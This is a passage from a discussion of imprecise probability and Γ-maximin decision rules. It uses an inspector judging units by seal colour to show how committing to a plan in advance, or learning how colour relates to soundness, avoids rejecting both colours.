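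Defenders of sets of priors can say that the wider range is correct. An inspector who has seen a green seal needs to know what share of green-sealed units are sound, and nobody has counted. Staying at exactly 90% would mean assuming, without evidence, that the colour is irrelevant.

That justifies the wider range, but not the inspector's decision to reject both colours. The inspector can avoid rejecting both by choosing a plan before looking at the seal. Approving the unit whatever its colour gives a 90% chance of a sound unit under every possibility in the table, so Γ-maximin selects that plan when applied to whole plans. The inspector then has to keep to the plan after seeing the seal, even though a fresh calculation would favour rejection. Salako and Muhammad apply the rule after the evidence has arrived, so their version does not give this protection.

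Another way is to find out more about how the colour relates to soundness. If the inspector can show that green units are at least as likely to be sound as red ones, the range is 90% to 100% for a green unit and 80% to 90% for a red one. The inspector would then approve the green units and reject the red ones.
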